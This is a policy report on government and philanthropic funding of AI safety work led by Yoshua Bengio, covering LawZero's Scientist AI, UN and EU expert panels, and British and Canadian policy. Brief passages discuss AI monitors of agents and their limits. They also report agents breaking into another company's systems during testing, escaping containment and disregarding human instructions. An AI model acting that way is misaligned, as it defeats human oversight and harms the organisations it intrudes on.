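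LawZero has said that it chose to be a non-profit to be "insulated from market and government pressures". Non-profit status does help insulate it from the market, because no shareholder can demand a product before it is safe. It does much less to protect LawZero from governments. Once LawZero has hired 200 people and signed leases for computing, it will need its funding renewed, and Bengio may hesitate to criticise the ministers who decide whether to renew it. Money from two countries offers some protection, because LawZero could survive losing one of two public funders more easily than losing its only one. Private donors could also help it through a gap in public funding, though they could hardly support it at its new scale.

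### One laboratory, chosen directly

Canada and Germany selected LawZero without an open competition. One argument for doing so is urgency, since a government that takes warnings about AI seriously will not want to spend two years designing a funding programme. On the day of the announcement, Bengio warned that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails similar to those on nuclear weapons, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). AFP reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported slowing development, and that the president of the European Commission planned to invite the leading companies to discuss it.

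Direct selection saved less time than this argument suggests. Seven months passed between the letter of intent and the commitment, while CIFAR took about five months from opening its first safety competition to announcing the winners. A competition for hundreds of millions would take longer than one for C$100,000 grants, but Ottawa could have invited rival proposals in February and still had several months to compare them.

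A better argument is that small grants cannot pay for this kind of research. Training a large model takes expensive computing and a permanent team of engineers, which no professor can fund with a one-year award. Companies have the resources but earn their money from systems that act for their users, so they have little reason to develop a powerful system that does not act. If governments want somebody to try, they probably have to pay for it, and Bengio has unusual scientific standing, a team already working on the idea and donors who took the first risk. The public money also makes him less dependent on those donors.

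A competition would have been of little use if the governments specifically wanted an AI without goals, since LawZero may have been the only serious bidder. But if they wanted the best way to make advanced AI safe, many other teams could have applied, including groups that study how models work internally, test them for dangerous behaviour or look for mathematical guarantees. Ministers described LawZero's approach as new and promising, but they never formally compared it with the alternatives, and being new is a weak reason to prefer it.

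Canada's half is more than five times CIFAR's entire C$27 million for outside researchers. It could pay for 1,500 grants like the one Bengio received from CIFAR in 2025, but the country doesn't have enough safety researchers to use that many well. A more realistic alternative would have been to give three or four laboratories about C$40 million each, roughly what LawZero raised at its launch, and to expand whichever made the most progress. Each laboratory would have had less computing power, but a mistake in one design would have wasted much less money. The governments could still get part of this benefit by paying LawZero in stages and asking outside scientists to review its results before each payment.

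Critics of technical solutions may have the broader concern that, without legislation, Canada will have paid to develop a guardrail that no company has to use. Canada still has no general AI law. Solomon has described LawZero's funding as one part of a strategy that also includes regulation and legislation, but funding a famous Canadian scientist is much easier politically than imposing duties on companies whose investment the government wants.

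### Will Scientist AI work?

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so governments committed money before anyone could test the finished system. *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (Digital Journal, July 2026) reported that LawZero had a formal safety case for its approach. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and engineers write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. Outsiders can examine the argument for its weakest step. But it shows only that the design is safe if its assumptions hold, and researchers will need a trained model to test those assumptions.

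Because harmful actions are rare, any guardrail can block many more harmless actions than dangerous ones. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, ten of them dangerous, and the monitor catches 99 percent of dangerous actions but also blocks 1 percent of harmless ones. It will stop about ten dangerous actions and some 10,000 harmless ones. A company could raise the threshold to reduce these interruptions, but the monitor would then miss more dangerous actions. Scientist AI therefore needs very accurate probabilities, not just honest ones, especially in unusual situations where there is little past evidence to learn from.

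AI safety researchers have also debated since the early 2010s whether a system that only answers questions would remain limited to that. Somebody could repeatedly ask Scientist AI which action would best achieve a goal and then take that action, which would make the system part of an agent. LawZero can reduce this risk by controlling who uses the system and for what. That becomes harder if it publishes the model as a public good, because people who download a model can usually remove its restrictions.

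The monitor may also have to be about as capable as the agents it watches, since a weaker system could miss a sophisticated attack. LawZero would then have to keep up with companies that spend far more. Its C$300 million is less than Amazon's average daily capital spending in 2025. LawZero may not need to match that spending, because judging a proposed action can be easier than inventing it, just as checking a proof is often easier than finding one. It is still unclear how much easier judging is, and the products due in 2027 should provide some of the first direct evidence.

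## Other public posts held by Bengio and fellow academics

Canada and Germany have backed LawZero mainly with money. The United Nations and the European Union have given official roles in AI to more than a hundred experts, including Bengio. These roles carry a mandate and some standing but little or no pay. Britain has also hired professors part-time to help run its own research. Public backing for academics therefore extends well beyond the Report and CAISI, although Bengio holds a post in most of the places that provide it.

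### The UN Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN Scientific Panel, by consensus on 26 August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they must summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI without prescribing policy. They can also publish shorter briefs on subjects they choose, but their remit excludes military AI.

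Anyone except UN staff could apply. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, put forward 40 of them, 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. He had to balance regions, disciplines and gender, consider governments' nominees, and take no more than two people from any country or employer.

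In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the whole list by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative called the panel and a related series of UN meetings a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The panel still includes two Americans. Ukraine abstained and objected to Russia's nominee, citing his role at a state-owned bank as a possible conflict of interest. Britain's representative urged the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, as Britain had done for the Report.

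At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The General Assembly requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio has less control as co-chair than he had as the Report's Chair. His term as Chair ran until 31 March, so he held both posts for four weeks.

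### Unpaid members and a secretariat with donors

The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) describes membership as a "non-remunerated position". In the three months before their first publication, the members met in person for three days and online more than 60 times, presumably while their usual employers paid them. AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, warned that scientists in poorer countries might struggle to take part if their jobs already left them short of resources. The General Assembly encouraged donors to pay for travel from developing countries, but travel funding doesn't free members from teaching.

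The General Assembly didn't give the secretariat a new budget either, and asked Guterres to provide staff "within existing resources". At the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a South African journalist pointed out that the UN was talking about running out of money in July, when governments would meet to discuss the first report. Guterres replied that he had no doubt there would be funding for a purpose of such global interest, and that member states had to pay their dues.

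Some of the support came from outside the regular budget. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors of money or help in kind. Omidyar Network is the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The list gives no amounts, so it is unclear how much of the support is private. Still, a philanthropic funder openly supports the UN's work, whereas nobody has traced private money to the Report. Germany now backs two organisations that Bengio helps to lead.

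The UN secretariat has 21 named people, compared with 14 at the Report's Secretariat in February 2026. Many of the 21 belong to other UN bodies, such as UNESCO, and probably do this work alongside their usual jobs. Two people handle fundraising and logistics. Three editors from the United Nations University help with the drafting, and they answer to the members on content to protect the members' independence.

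The members' terms run until February 2029, but the General Assembly may reconsider the arrangement in 2027, when it reviews the wider digital agreement that led to it. By then the secretariat will need either more donations or a regular budget.

### Where the UN's work overlaps with the Report

The members published their preliminary report on 1 July 2026, in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva. They warned above all that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. They also covered health, education, farming, the economy, human rights and child safety. They reported that more than three million researchers use the protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, an AI system, and that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers.

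According to Mila, several of whose people contributed to the work, Bengio and Ressa avoided policy recommendations to keep it from becoming politicised. They also acknowledged that the evidence on AI's environmental footprint and its effects on whole economies was too uneven for firm conclusions.

The UN Scientific Panel has a much broader mandate than the Report because it must assess benefits as well as risks. Its members also come from many more countries than the Report's writers. But neither the panel nor the Report may prescribe policy, and no government approves the text of either. UN officials don't review the panel's findings.

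The two publications overlap most on AI's capabilities, criminal misuse, the weaknesses of safety tests and loss of control over AI agents. Both describe an "evidence dilemma", in which officials need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

Bengio's team had narrowed the Report partly to avoid this kind of duplication, but the division of labour lasted only a few months. On 21 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together*, about agents that had broken into another company's systems while OpenAI was testing them. Loss of control is also one of the Report's main subjects. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents, especially as the agents become more capable. It did not predict a severe loss of control,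 but it also did not take the uncertainty as a sign that agents would stay controllable.

The panel says in its FAQ that it does not duplicate other bodies' work, and it contrasts its continuing assessments with "one-off reports". The Report was not a one-off, since it had already gone through two full editions. Pouget and colleagues proposed two coordinated assessments. The Carnegie Endowment's (2024) summary of their proposal lists the network of national safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council as possible hosts for the one on advanced AI. In practice, Bengio has probably done much of the coordination.

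Some duplication is useful because officials have more reason to trust a conclusion that two teams reach separately, although this benefit is weaker when the same person chaired both. The overlap could also make a third edition of the Report harder to justify to the British Treasury, since the next UN report is due in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

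### Academics who help write and enforce EU rules

The EU has given academics more direct influence over companies. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the law.

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, recruited independent experts to draft the code. Its *Call for expression of interest* (2024) sought unpaid chairs and vice-chairs for four working groups. Candidates had to be available every week from September 2024 to April 2025, with some intensive periods, and could have no financial or other interest that might affect their independence.

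Thirteen experts took the posts. Bengio led the group on technical risks, according to DailyAI's *EU kickstarts AI code of practice to balance innovation & safety*. Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the Report's first edition, was a vice-chair of Bengio's group. Rishi Bommasani, another of its writers, and Nuria Oliver, Spain's nominee on the Report's Expert Advisory Panel, helped lead the group on transparency and copyright. Three influential members of the European Parliament questioned the timing of the appointments and the choice of leaders, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

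The chairs, who were unpaid, started from almost 430 submissions (Sharing4Good's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reprints the Commission's account) and went through three drafts. They did not need consensus and kept some rules that many participants opposed. The final code came out in July 2025, more than two months late. The AI Office and a board of EU member states then had to judge it adequate, and companies could refuse to sign. Twenty-six signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The chairs had promised not to disclose details of the drafting for five years without permission, so it is hard to tell how much the companies or the AI Office changed the text.

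On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 experts to a scientific panel that helps to enforce the Act (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). They serve for two years and can be reappointed. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and Bengio is one of the 11 members from elsewhere. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge as chair. According to the University of Cambridge, two of his colleagues at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and two former members of the centre also joined. The centre, like Mila, therefore has a strong presence on official panels.

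Besides advising, the members can, by a simple majority, send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a specific risk across the EU. The AI Office can then demand documents, test the model or require the company to act. With the support of a third of the members, the panel can also ask the AI Office to seek information from a company, though the AI Office may refuse. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes these powers on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the Future of Life Institute, one of LawZero's first donors. On 9 October 2026 the members held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models, according to the European Commission.

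The European Commission covers the panel members' travel, but pays them for work only when it appoints them to a task that the AI Office has requested. Its rules on their independence are stricter than Britain's rules for the Report's writers. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) bars members from working for, or having a contract with, any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. It also requires them to publish a declaration of interests, which covers financial and other support for their research organisation over the past five years.

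These rules could soon matter for Bengio. NVIDIA announced its donation of computing to LawZero eight weeks after his appointment, and the declaration covers this kind of support. LawZero plans to demonstrate products in 2027, and it might become a provider itself if it puts them on the European market. The Commission would then have to decide whether Bengio, as LawZero's co-president, could stay on the panel.

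### Part-time posts in Britain

AISI has hired professors as government employees. Yarin Gal, who leads a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director of AISI's predecessor in 2023 and kept his university post. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, later became a research director at AISI while remaining a professor. Such jobs give academics colleagues, computing power and access to models that companies rarely share with universities, but the government may want to keep some of their results confidential.

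In August 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British state body that funds ambitious research, appointed Bengio scientific director of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme aimed to develop mathematical guarantees that an AI system is safe, a goal close to LawZero's. David Dalrymple ran the programme as its director, and Bengio's role was to give scientific advice.

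| Post | Appointed by | Pay | Term | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member, UN Scientific Panel | UN General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | None | Three years, to February 2029 | Writes reports and briefs; cannot regulate |
| Chair or vice-chair, EU code of practice | European AI Office | None | September 2024 to July 2025 | Drafted the code, which officials then had to approve |
| Member, EU scientific panel | European Commission | Travel, and fees for requested tasks | Two years, renewable | Can vote to alert the AI Office to a risky model |
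| Part-time research director, AISI | AISI | Salary | Set by contract | Directs government research |
| Scientific director, Safeguarded AI | ARIA | Unclear | From August 2024 | Advises the programme |

Pay has little to do with power in these posts. The EU's chairs were unpaid but drafted rules for an entire industry, while AISI's professors earn a salary but have no authority over companies. Governments get much of this expertise cheaply because somebody else pays the experts. This is often a publicly funded university, but it may be private donors for someone like Adam Gleave, who runs the non-profit FAR.AI and sits on the EU's panel. Unpaid public posts can therefore depend on private money, and they favour people who already have a secure income.

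### The concentration of standing in Bengio

By the end of 2026, Bengio co-chaired the UN Scientific Panel, sat on the EU's panel and the Alignment Project's advisory board, and led the group that advises Canadian ministers on AI safety. He was also a professor, held a CIFAR chair, advised Mila and was co-president of LawZero. Bengio is the only person on both the UN and EU panels, which have 99 members between them.

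Governments could mistake a single viewpoint for several. A minister who reads the Report and the UN's brief, then hears Bengio speak, may think that three separate sources have reached the same conclusion. All three may be right about loss of control, but they are not fully independent, and an error in Bengio's judgement could affect all of them. Some of the people who worked with him on the Report also helped to write the EU's code, which makes the problem worse.

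Bengio's roles can also conflict. The UN Scientific Panel published its brief on loss of control five days after Canada and Germany announced their funding for LawZero. That same week he told the Security Council that governments should license frontier AI, require liability insurance and work together on AI that is safe by design, which is LawZero's purpose. He was entitled to say so, but the panel he co-chairs must not prescribe policy, and few listeners will keep track of which role he is speaking in.

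The arrangement also depends on Bengio's health and reputation. The UN and EU panels could replace him fairly easily, because the UN's members can elect another co-chair and the Commission keeps a reserve list of experts. Replacing him at LawZero would be much harder, since governments funded it largely because of his ideas and scientific standing. A scandal or a badly mistaken prediction would do more damage than an illness, because it would cast doubt on all the bodies he has led.

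The case for relying on Bengio is that very few people could do these jobs as well. He helped invent the technology he warns about, and scientists who disagree with him about the risks still respect his research. The other members of the UN Scientific Panel also chose him, weeks after 117 governments voted for the list that included him. Fewer ministers might have read an equally good report by a less famous chair.

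Bengio also works with people who see the problem differently. In the UN's September announcement, he said the incident raised serious questions about how companies train agents. Qinghua Lu, an Australian member who specialises in AI engineering, stressed what aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have learned about managing dangerous systems, though she doubted that this would be enough. The members' default explanation for the incident was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and they presented the possibility that training gives agents goals of their own as a graver concern. If the panel had simply repeated Bengio's views, it would probably have made agents' goals the default explanation.

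Other experts can limit Bengio's influence on a text, but governments have more control over how many chairs he holds. His published term as the Report's Chair has ended, so Britain could appoint someone else for a third edition and keep him as an adviser. The Report might attract less attention without his name on the cover, but any agreement with the UN's findings would mean more.

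## What governments do with the advice, and how they withdraw support

Bengio's roles give him readers in many governments, but a minister can praise a report and then do nothing about it. Grading each official use of the Report helps to separate influence from praise. Officials cite the Report when they name it as a source, and copy it when they reuse its wording, its list of risks or its research questions. The Report is decisive only if they would have acted differently without it. This is hard to prove because the Report recommends no policies, so nobody can compare what Bengio's team advised with what a government did.

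### Applause, citation and copying

Public praise for the report is easy to find. In January 2025 the UK government predicted that the first full edition would become "the global handbook on AI safety". When the second came out, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, spoke of a "strong scientific evidence-base" for decisions. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, praised specific methods, including "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises in advance to add a safeguard if its model reaches a dangerous capability. Neither minister committed to any action. Both statements appeared in a PR Newswire release from the Chair's office, which had an incentive to choose favourable ones.

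Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarises the Report's findings on a web page, *International AI safety report 2026*, last updated in June 2026. The page also names Australia's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel and lists four Australian organisations that contributed. It brings the Report to officials and businesses who might not otherwise read it, but it isn't evidence that the Report changed any policy.

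Canada comes closest to copying from the Report, because CAISI took the first priorities of its research programme from it. But the Report did not determine CAISI's budget, since the government announced the C$50 million in April 2024, a month before the interim version came out. The much larger commitment to LawZero is also hard to trace to the Report. Ministers justified it by the promise of Bengio's design, though chairing the Report had probably raised his standing with them.

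The EU's code of practice looks at first like the Report's greatest success, since the two cover much the same risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names four that every company signing its safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful people. Signatories also agree to release a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable, and normally to have qualified outsiders test it.

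But the chapter does not refer to the Report. The drafters were willing to point companies to outside research, since they mention a study by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting a model's weights (the numbers it has learned in training). They also had an older source for their list of risks, because the passage of the AI Act that they cite already covers weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before the interim report. The chapter would therefore probably list the same risks even if nobody had commissioned the Report.

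Bengio was able to influence the code because the European Commission had appointed him to help write it. His influence is limited, since the Commission considers the safety chapter relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

A missing citation doesn't prove that the Report had no effect, because officials often absorb an idea and forget where it came from. Their behaviour soon after receiving the Report is better evidence of its effect.

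### Britain's turn from safety to security

In February 2025, about two weeks after Bengio's team published the first full edition, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The Technology Secretary told Parliament that he had concerns about national security and global governance. He had sent the Report to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, on the day it came out, and she was disappointed by the refusal. According to Wiggin, a London law firm, she also noted that a much-anticipated AI bill had still not appeared, and called the two developments together "an apparent watering down" of Britain's position.

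The same month, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, explains that security means protecting AI systems from hostile actors, while safety covers the full range of harm to people and society, including unintended harm. AISI replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials and moved away from phrases such as "unequal outcomes". The Technology Secretary at the time also questioned whether the institute's staff should study bias, discrimination and freedom of expression.

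Five months after AISI changed its name, Canada joined its Alignment Project. Alignment is a safety problem even when there is no attacker, so Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, goes too far in concluding that AISI now works only on security.

Britain increased its support for Bengio. Two months after the renaming, DSIT announced the second, much larger contract for Mila, and the Technology Secretary extended Bengio's appointment. The Report kept the word "safety" in its title.

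Academics who study bias and discrimination have more reason to complain. AISI no longer wanted to be associated with their subjects, so they lost a mandate and probably a potential source of funding. They also lost their place in the Report when Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 edition, though there is no sign that British officials asked for that change.

### Summits about growth

The hosts renamed the summits as the purpose of the series changed. It began as the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, but France held an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit.

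At the Paris AI summit, the American vice president, JD Vance, told other leaders that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", Axios (2025) reported. President Emmanuel Macron promoted French AI companies. Discussion of risk moved to side rooms, chiefly because of American pressure, according to a commentary in The Straits Times. The AI researcher Stuart Russell felt that the organisers had turned to "commercial opportunities" instead. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that governments might achieve more by focusing more narrowly on security risks, which is close to what Britain did. The G7 also scaled back its concern with safety in favour of messages about prosperity, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security.

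India had different reasons for broadening the agenda. Vaishnaw wanted open models and fair access to computing power, which matter more to countries with few AI companies of their own than the behaviour of the most advanced systems does. Bengio's team published the second edition two weeks before the Indian summit, but many delegates had come to discuss other topics.

Bengio lost no funding when the summits changed purpose, because they had never paid for the Report. They had given him a deadline and an audience of ministers who had to prepare for a discussion of risk, and the change affected the audience more than the deadline. The Indian summit also helped him, because Solomon announced the letter of intent with LawZero alongside it.

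### The United States drops out

In January 2025 the UK government named the United States among the 30 countries that had put forward experts for the first full edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) counts 29 nations with a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel for the second edition. IISD, a Canadian think tank, lists 28 countries, apparently leaving out Britain, and the United States is not among them. Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the new edition, although it had commented on earlier drafts.

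The US government did not explain its refusal. It may have disliked the content, but it had also just left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, so a general retreat from international bodies is at least as good an explanation.

The American refusal to back the Report had little practical effect, because no government can veto the text and Britain funded it. American universities and companies continued to supply writers and reviewers. But the Report lost some standing, because any minister who wants to ignore it can now point out that the country with most of the leading AI companies doesn't back it. Bengio also has no American nominee to promote the findings in Washington.

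American officials have weakened the cooperation around the Report in other ways. In June 2025 they renamed their own safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Rachovitsa, the institute took no part in the second and third rounds of joint testing with other countries' institutes. The United States and Britain also proposed renaming the international network of safety institutes. The director of South Korea's institute answered that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear", and the other members had rejected the change by November 2025.

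### Canada's return to safety

Canada continued to back the Report, but its ministers' priorities changed twice. *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*, a Canadian Press story on infonews.ca from June 2025, describes the first change. The government planned to focus on AI's economic potential at the G7 summit it was about to host, and had not indicated whether it would revive the AI bill that had died in January. Even when announcing CAISI's first research grants, Solomon talked about a more productive economy and leading the G7 in growth.

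The government kept spending on AI safety while ministers' speeches stressed adoption. CAISI kept its budget, CIFAR awarded its first grants, and the government signed the letter of intent with LawZero. The further C$50 million for CAISI came in June 2026, three months before ministers began to sound more worried.

Academics who wanted a law had less success. In 2024 Bengio urged a parliamentary committee to put a law in place immediately, even if imperfect. He wanted it to cover systems that could help people design weapons or cyberattacks, and systems that found ways to copy themselves against their instructions. Two years later Canada still had no general AI law.

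The second change came in September 2026. The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The heads of both companies then agreed that the industry should slow down. Documented cases of AI systems disregarding human instructions added to the alarm, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026).

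Prime Minister Mark Carney responded within days by proposing an international "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. On 21 September he signed a call at the UN for control of frontier models. The next day, Canada and 19 other countries asked for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected any push to regulate it (The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026)).

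Bengio had been giving similar warnings for three years, so the timing suggests that incidents and company executives influenced ministers more than scientific reports did. His earlier work may still have affected what they did next, because CAISI already existed and LawZero was ready for investment. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading on AI safety, Solomon cited proposed chatbot rules and the C$150 million for Bengio's research, so the laboratory also gave the government something to show critics.

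Two agreements followed in the autumn. On 13 October, Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security. They will work on common standards, share more information, including through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and hold regular exchanges on what frontier AI can do (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada). They will also explore staff exchanges, which could help their institutes but offer nothing definite to university researchers. The two governments named no sum and mentioned neither the Report nor Bengio. They repeated Prime Minister Andy Burnham's promise to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, which he could cite as a reason to pay for a third edition of the Report.

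On 9 November, Canada announced that it had joined five other countries and ten AI companies in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026) reports that the companies promised to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had been asking for measures like these. The declaration closely matches Bengio's advice, but so many other people were asking for the same things by November that nobody can show his advice was decisive.

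It is also unclear how anyone will enforce the promises. The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, and Britain is not among the countries that Scott lists. If the companies keep their promises, academics could gain access to models that they would otherwise struggle to study. For some academics, that access would be more useful than another small grant.

It is still unclear which AI risks Solomon emphasizes most. At the conference where he announced LawZero's funding, he avoided a direct question about whether AI threatened humanity's survival and said, "We take all the risks seriously." Two months later he called safety the government's "number one priority", but his examples were children, privacy and data (Jäger (2026), in *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*). Those examples are closer to CAISI's early research priorities than to Bengio's fear of losing control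 of AI.

Ministers also hear from people who disagree with Bengio. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, spoke on the same conference panel as Solomon and dismissed numerical estimates of extinction risk as a "gut vibe check". He also accused American companies of trying to shape regulation to keep competitors out. The Canadian government may take his objections seriously because it plans to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, more than ten times its commitment to LawZero.

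### Does public backing silence critics?

Researchers who depend on ministers with changing priorities may become cautious. Someone who wants a grant renewed or an appointment extended has a reason to leave out an awkward sentence, and outsiders would not know. In an unusually open case of official pressure, the American standards agency, NIST, told scientists who work with the renamed American institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, according to Rachovitsa. The instruction made clear that these terms were unwelcome, though it did not forbid anyone to study the subjects.

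Bengio's behaviour suggests that public backing does not silence every academic. In July 2026, as co-chair of the UN Scientific Panel, he said that AI was outpacing "governments' ability to adapt" and that science could not guarantee the technology would not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). In September he told the Security Council to act, a week after Canada and Germany had promised to fund LawZero. He was just as blunt about the companies whose agents had escaped containment, although several of the largest developers had reviewed his Report.

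When CAISI's research programme announced its first grants in June 2025, its co-director Catherine Régis told The Canadian Press that governments' shift from safety to adoption worried her.

These examples show that criticism is possible, but none was very risky. Bengio's complaints were mostly about governments in general, so no minister had to take them personally. When he asked Parliament for a law in 2024, the Canadian government had already introduced a bill. His call for more action on loss of control also suited governments that had just agreed to fund a laboratory to work on it. Régis softened her remark by adding that Canada could use its strength in research as soft power, an argument ministers would probably welcome.

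Bengio is also harder to silence than almost anyone else in the field. If a government dropped him, he would still have a professorship, a Turing Award and journalists who wanted to interview him. A postdoctoral researcher on a one-year CAISI grant has none of that protection and may hope to work for the government or one of the national institutes afterwards. Public funding is much more likely to make researchers in that position cautious, and Bengio's speeches are not evidence of whether it does.

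His own position is also less secure now, because a quarrel with ministers could cost LawZero most of its expected income. His past frankness is therefore only a limited guide to how he will behave. It would be tested harder if he had reason to criticise Canada or Germany by name, for example over a weak AI law, while LawZero was waiting for its next payment.

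## How much of the backing is public

How much Bengio, or any other academic in AI safety, would lose by quarrelling with ministers depends on how much of their funding comes from governments. For the arrangements described so far, governments provide between 12 and 94 percent of the known funding, depending on a few decisions about what to count, above all how to treat LawZero.

### The counting rules

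Most of the published sums are commitments. The largest is up to C$300 million for LawZero, and it is unclear how much of that Canada and Germany have paid. Even firmly committed money can take years to reach a laboratory. For example, CIFAR awarded less than a tenth of its safety money in 2025.

The sums below are in US dollars because Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder, reports in them. Bloomberg's *Canada Funds Quantum Firms to Keep Them From Flocking to US* (2025) equates C$92 million with US$66.8 million, or about US$0.73 to the Canadian dollar. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* equates £120 million with US$161 million, or about US$1.34 to the pound. Using one rate per currency for all years slightly distorts the older sums, but the number of years the funding is spread over affects the annual figures far more. LawZero's maximum of US$218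 million would come to US$73 million a year over three years and US$22 million a year over ten.

Bengio can spend a grant awarded to him on his own projects, while most of CAISI's budget pays for other people's work. Both are public backing for AI safety, but only the grant makes Bengio less dependent on donors.

The same money can easily be counted several times. The C$1 million that Canada gave the Alignment Project, for example, comes out of CAISI's budget, appears in CIFAR's list of grants and is presumably part of the total that the project's backers announced. The table includes it once, under CAISI.

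The table covers money given specifically for AI safety and Bengio's own research grants, which he can spend on safety. It leaves out professors' salaries, as well as the two big IVADO awards and the gifts from Google and Facebook, which paid for AI research in general.

| Money | Source | Total (US$ million) | Period | Per year (US$ million) | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI Research Program | Public | 19.6 | Probably five years | 3.9 | Outside researchers, after CIFAR's costs |
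| Rest of CAISI's first budget | Public | 16.7 | Five years | 3.3 | Federal office and the National Research Council |
| CAISI's expansion, June 2026 | Public | 36.3 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| LawZero, from Canada | Public | Up to 109 | Unknown | Unknown | LawZero |
| LawZero, from Germany | Public | Up to 109 | Unknown | Unknown | LawZero's German site |
| The Report's contracts | Public | 1.3 | November 2023 to March 2026 | 0.5 | Mila, and a translation company |
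| Bengio's NSERC grant and Herzberg medal | Public | Up to 1.1 | Five years each | 0.2 | Bengio's research |
| Bengio's CIFAR chair | Public | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Bengio's research |
| The Report's Secretariat | Public, perhaps partly private | Unknown | Since 2023 | Unknown | Staff at AISI and Mila |
| LawZero's early donors | Philanthropic | More than 35 | Unknown | Unknown | LawZero |
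| Open Philanthropy's two Montreal grants | Philanthropic | 4.4 | Four years and two years | 0.6, then 1.0 | Mila, Bengio's group and two McGill professors |
| UN Scientific Panel's secretariat | Public and philanthropic | Unknown | Since 2026 | Unknown | UN staff and meetings |
| NVIDIA's computing donation | Company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | LawZero |
| Alignment Project, excluding Canada's share | Public, philanthropic and company | 20.3 | Unknown | Unknown | Researchers in several countries |

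Known public funding totals about US$293 million, and known philanthropic funding about US$39 million. Neither total includes the Alignment Project, because its backers' shares are unknown. The total from companies is also unknown, but it may not be small, since computing is one of LawZero's main costs.

### How the answer changes

Funding promised to LawZero makes up nearly three-quarters of the public total, so this one laboratory accounts for most of the difference between the counting methods.

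| What counts | Public (US$ million) | Philanthropic (US$ million) | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every commitment, with LawZero at its ceiling | 293 | 39 | 88% |
| The same, if governments pay LawZero half the ceiling | 184 | 39 | 82% |
| Every commitment except the governments' promise to LawZero | 75 | 39 | 66% |
| Every commitment except LawZero's money from any source | 75 | 4 | 94% |
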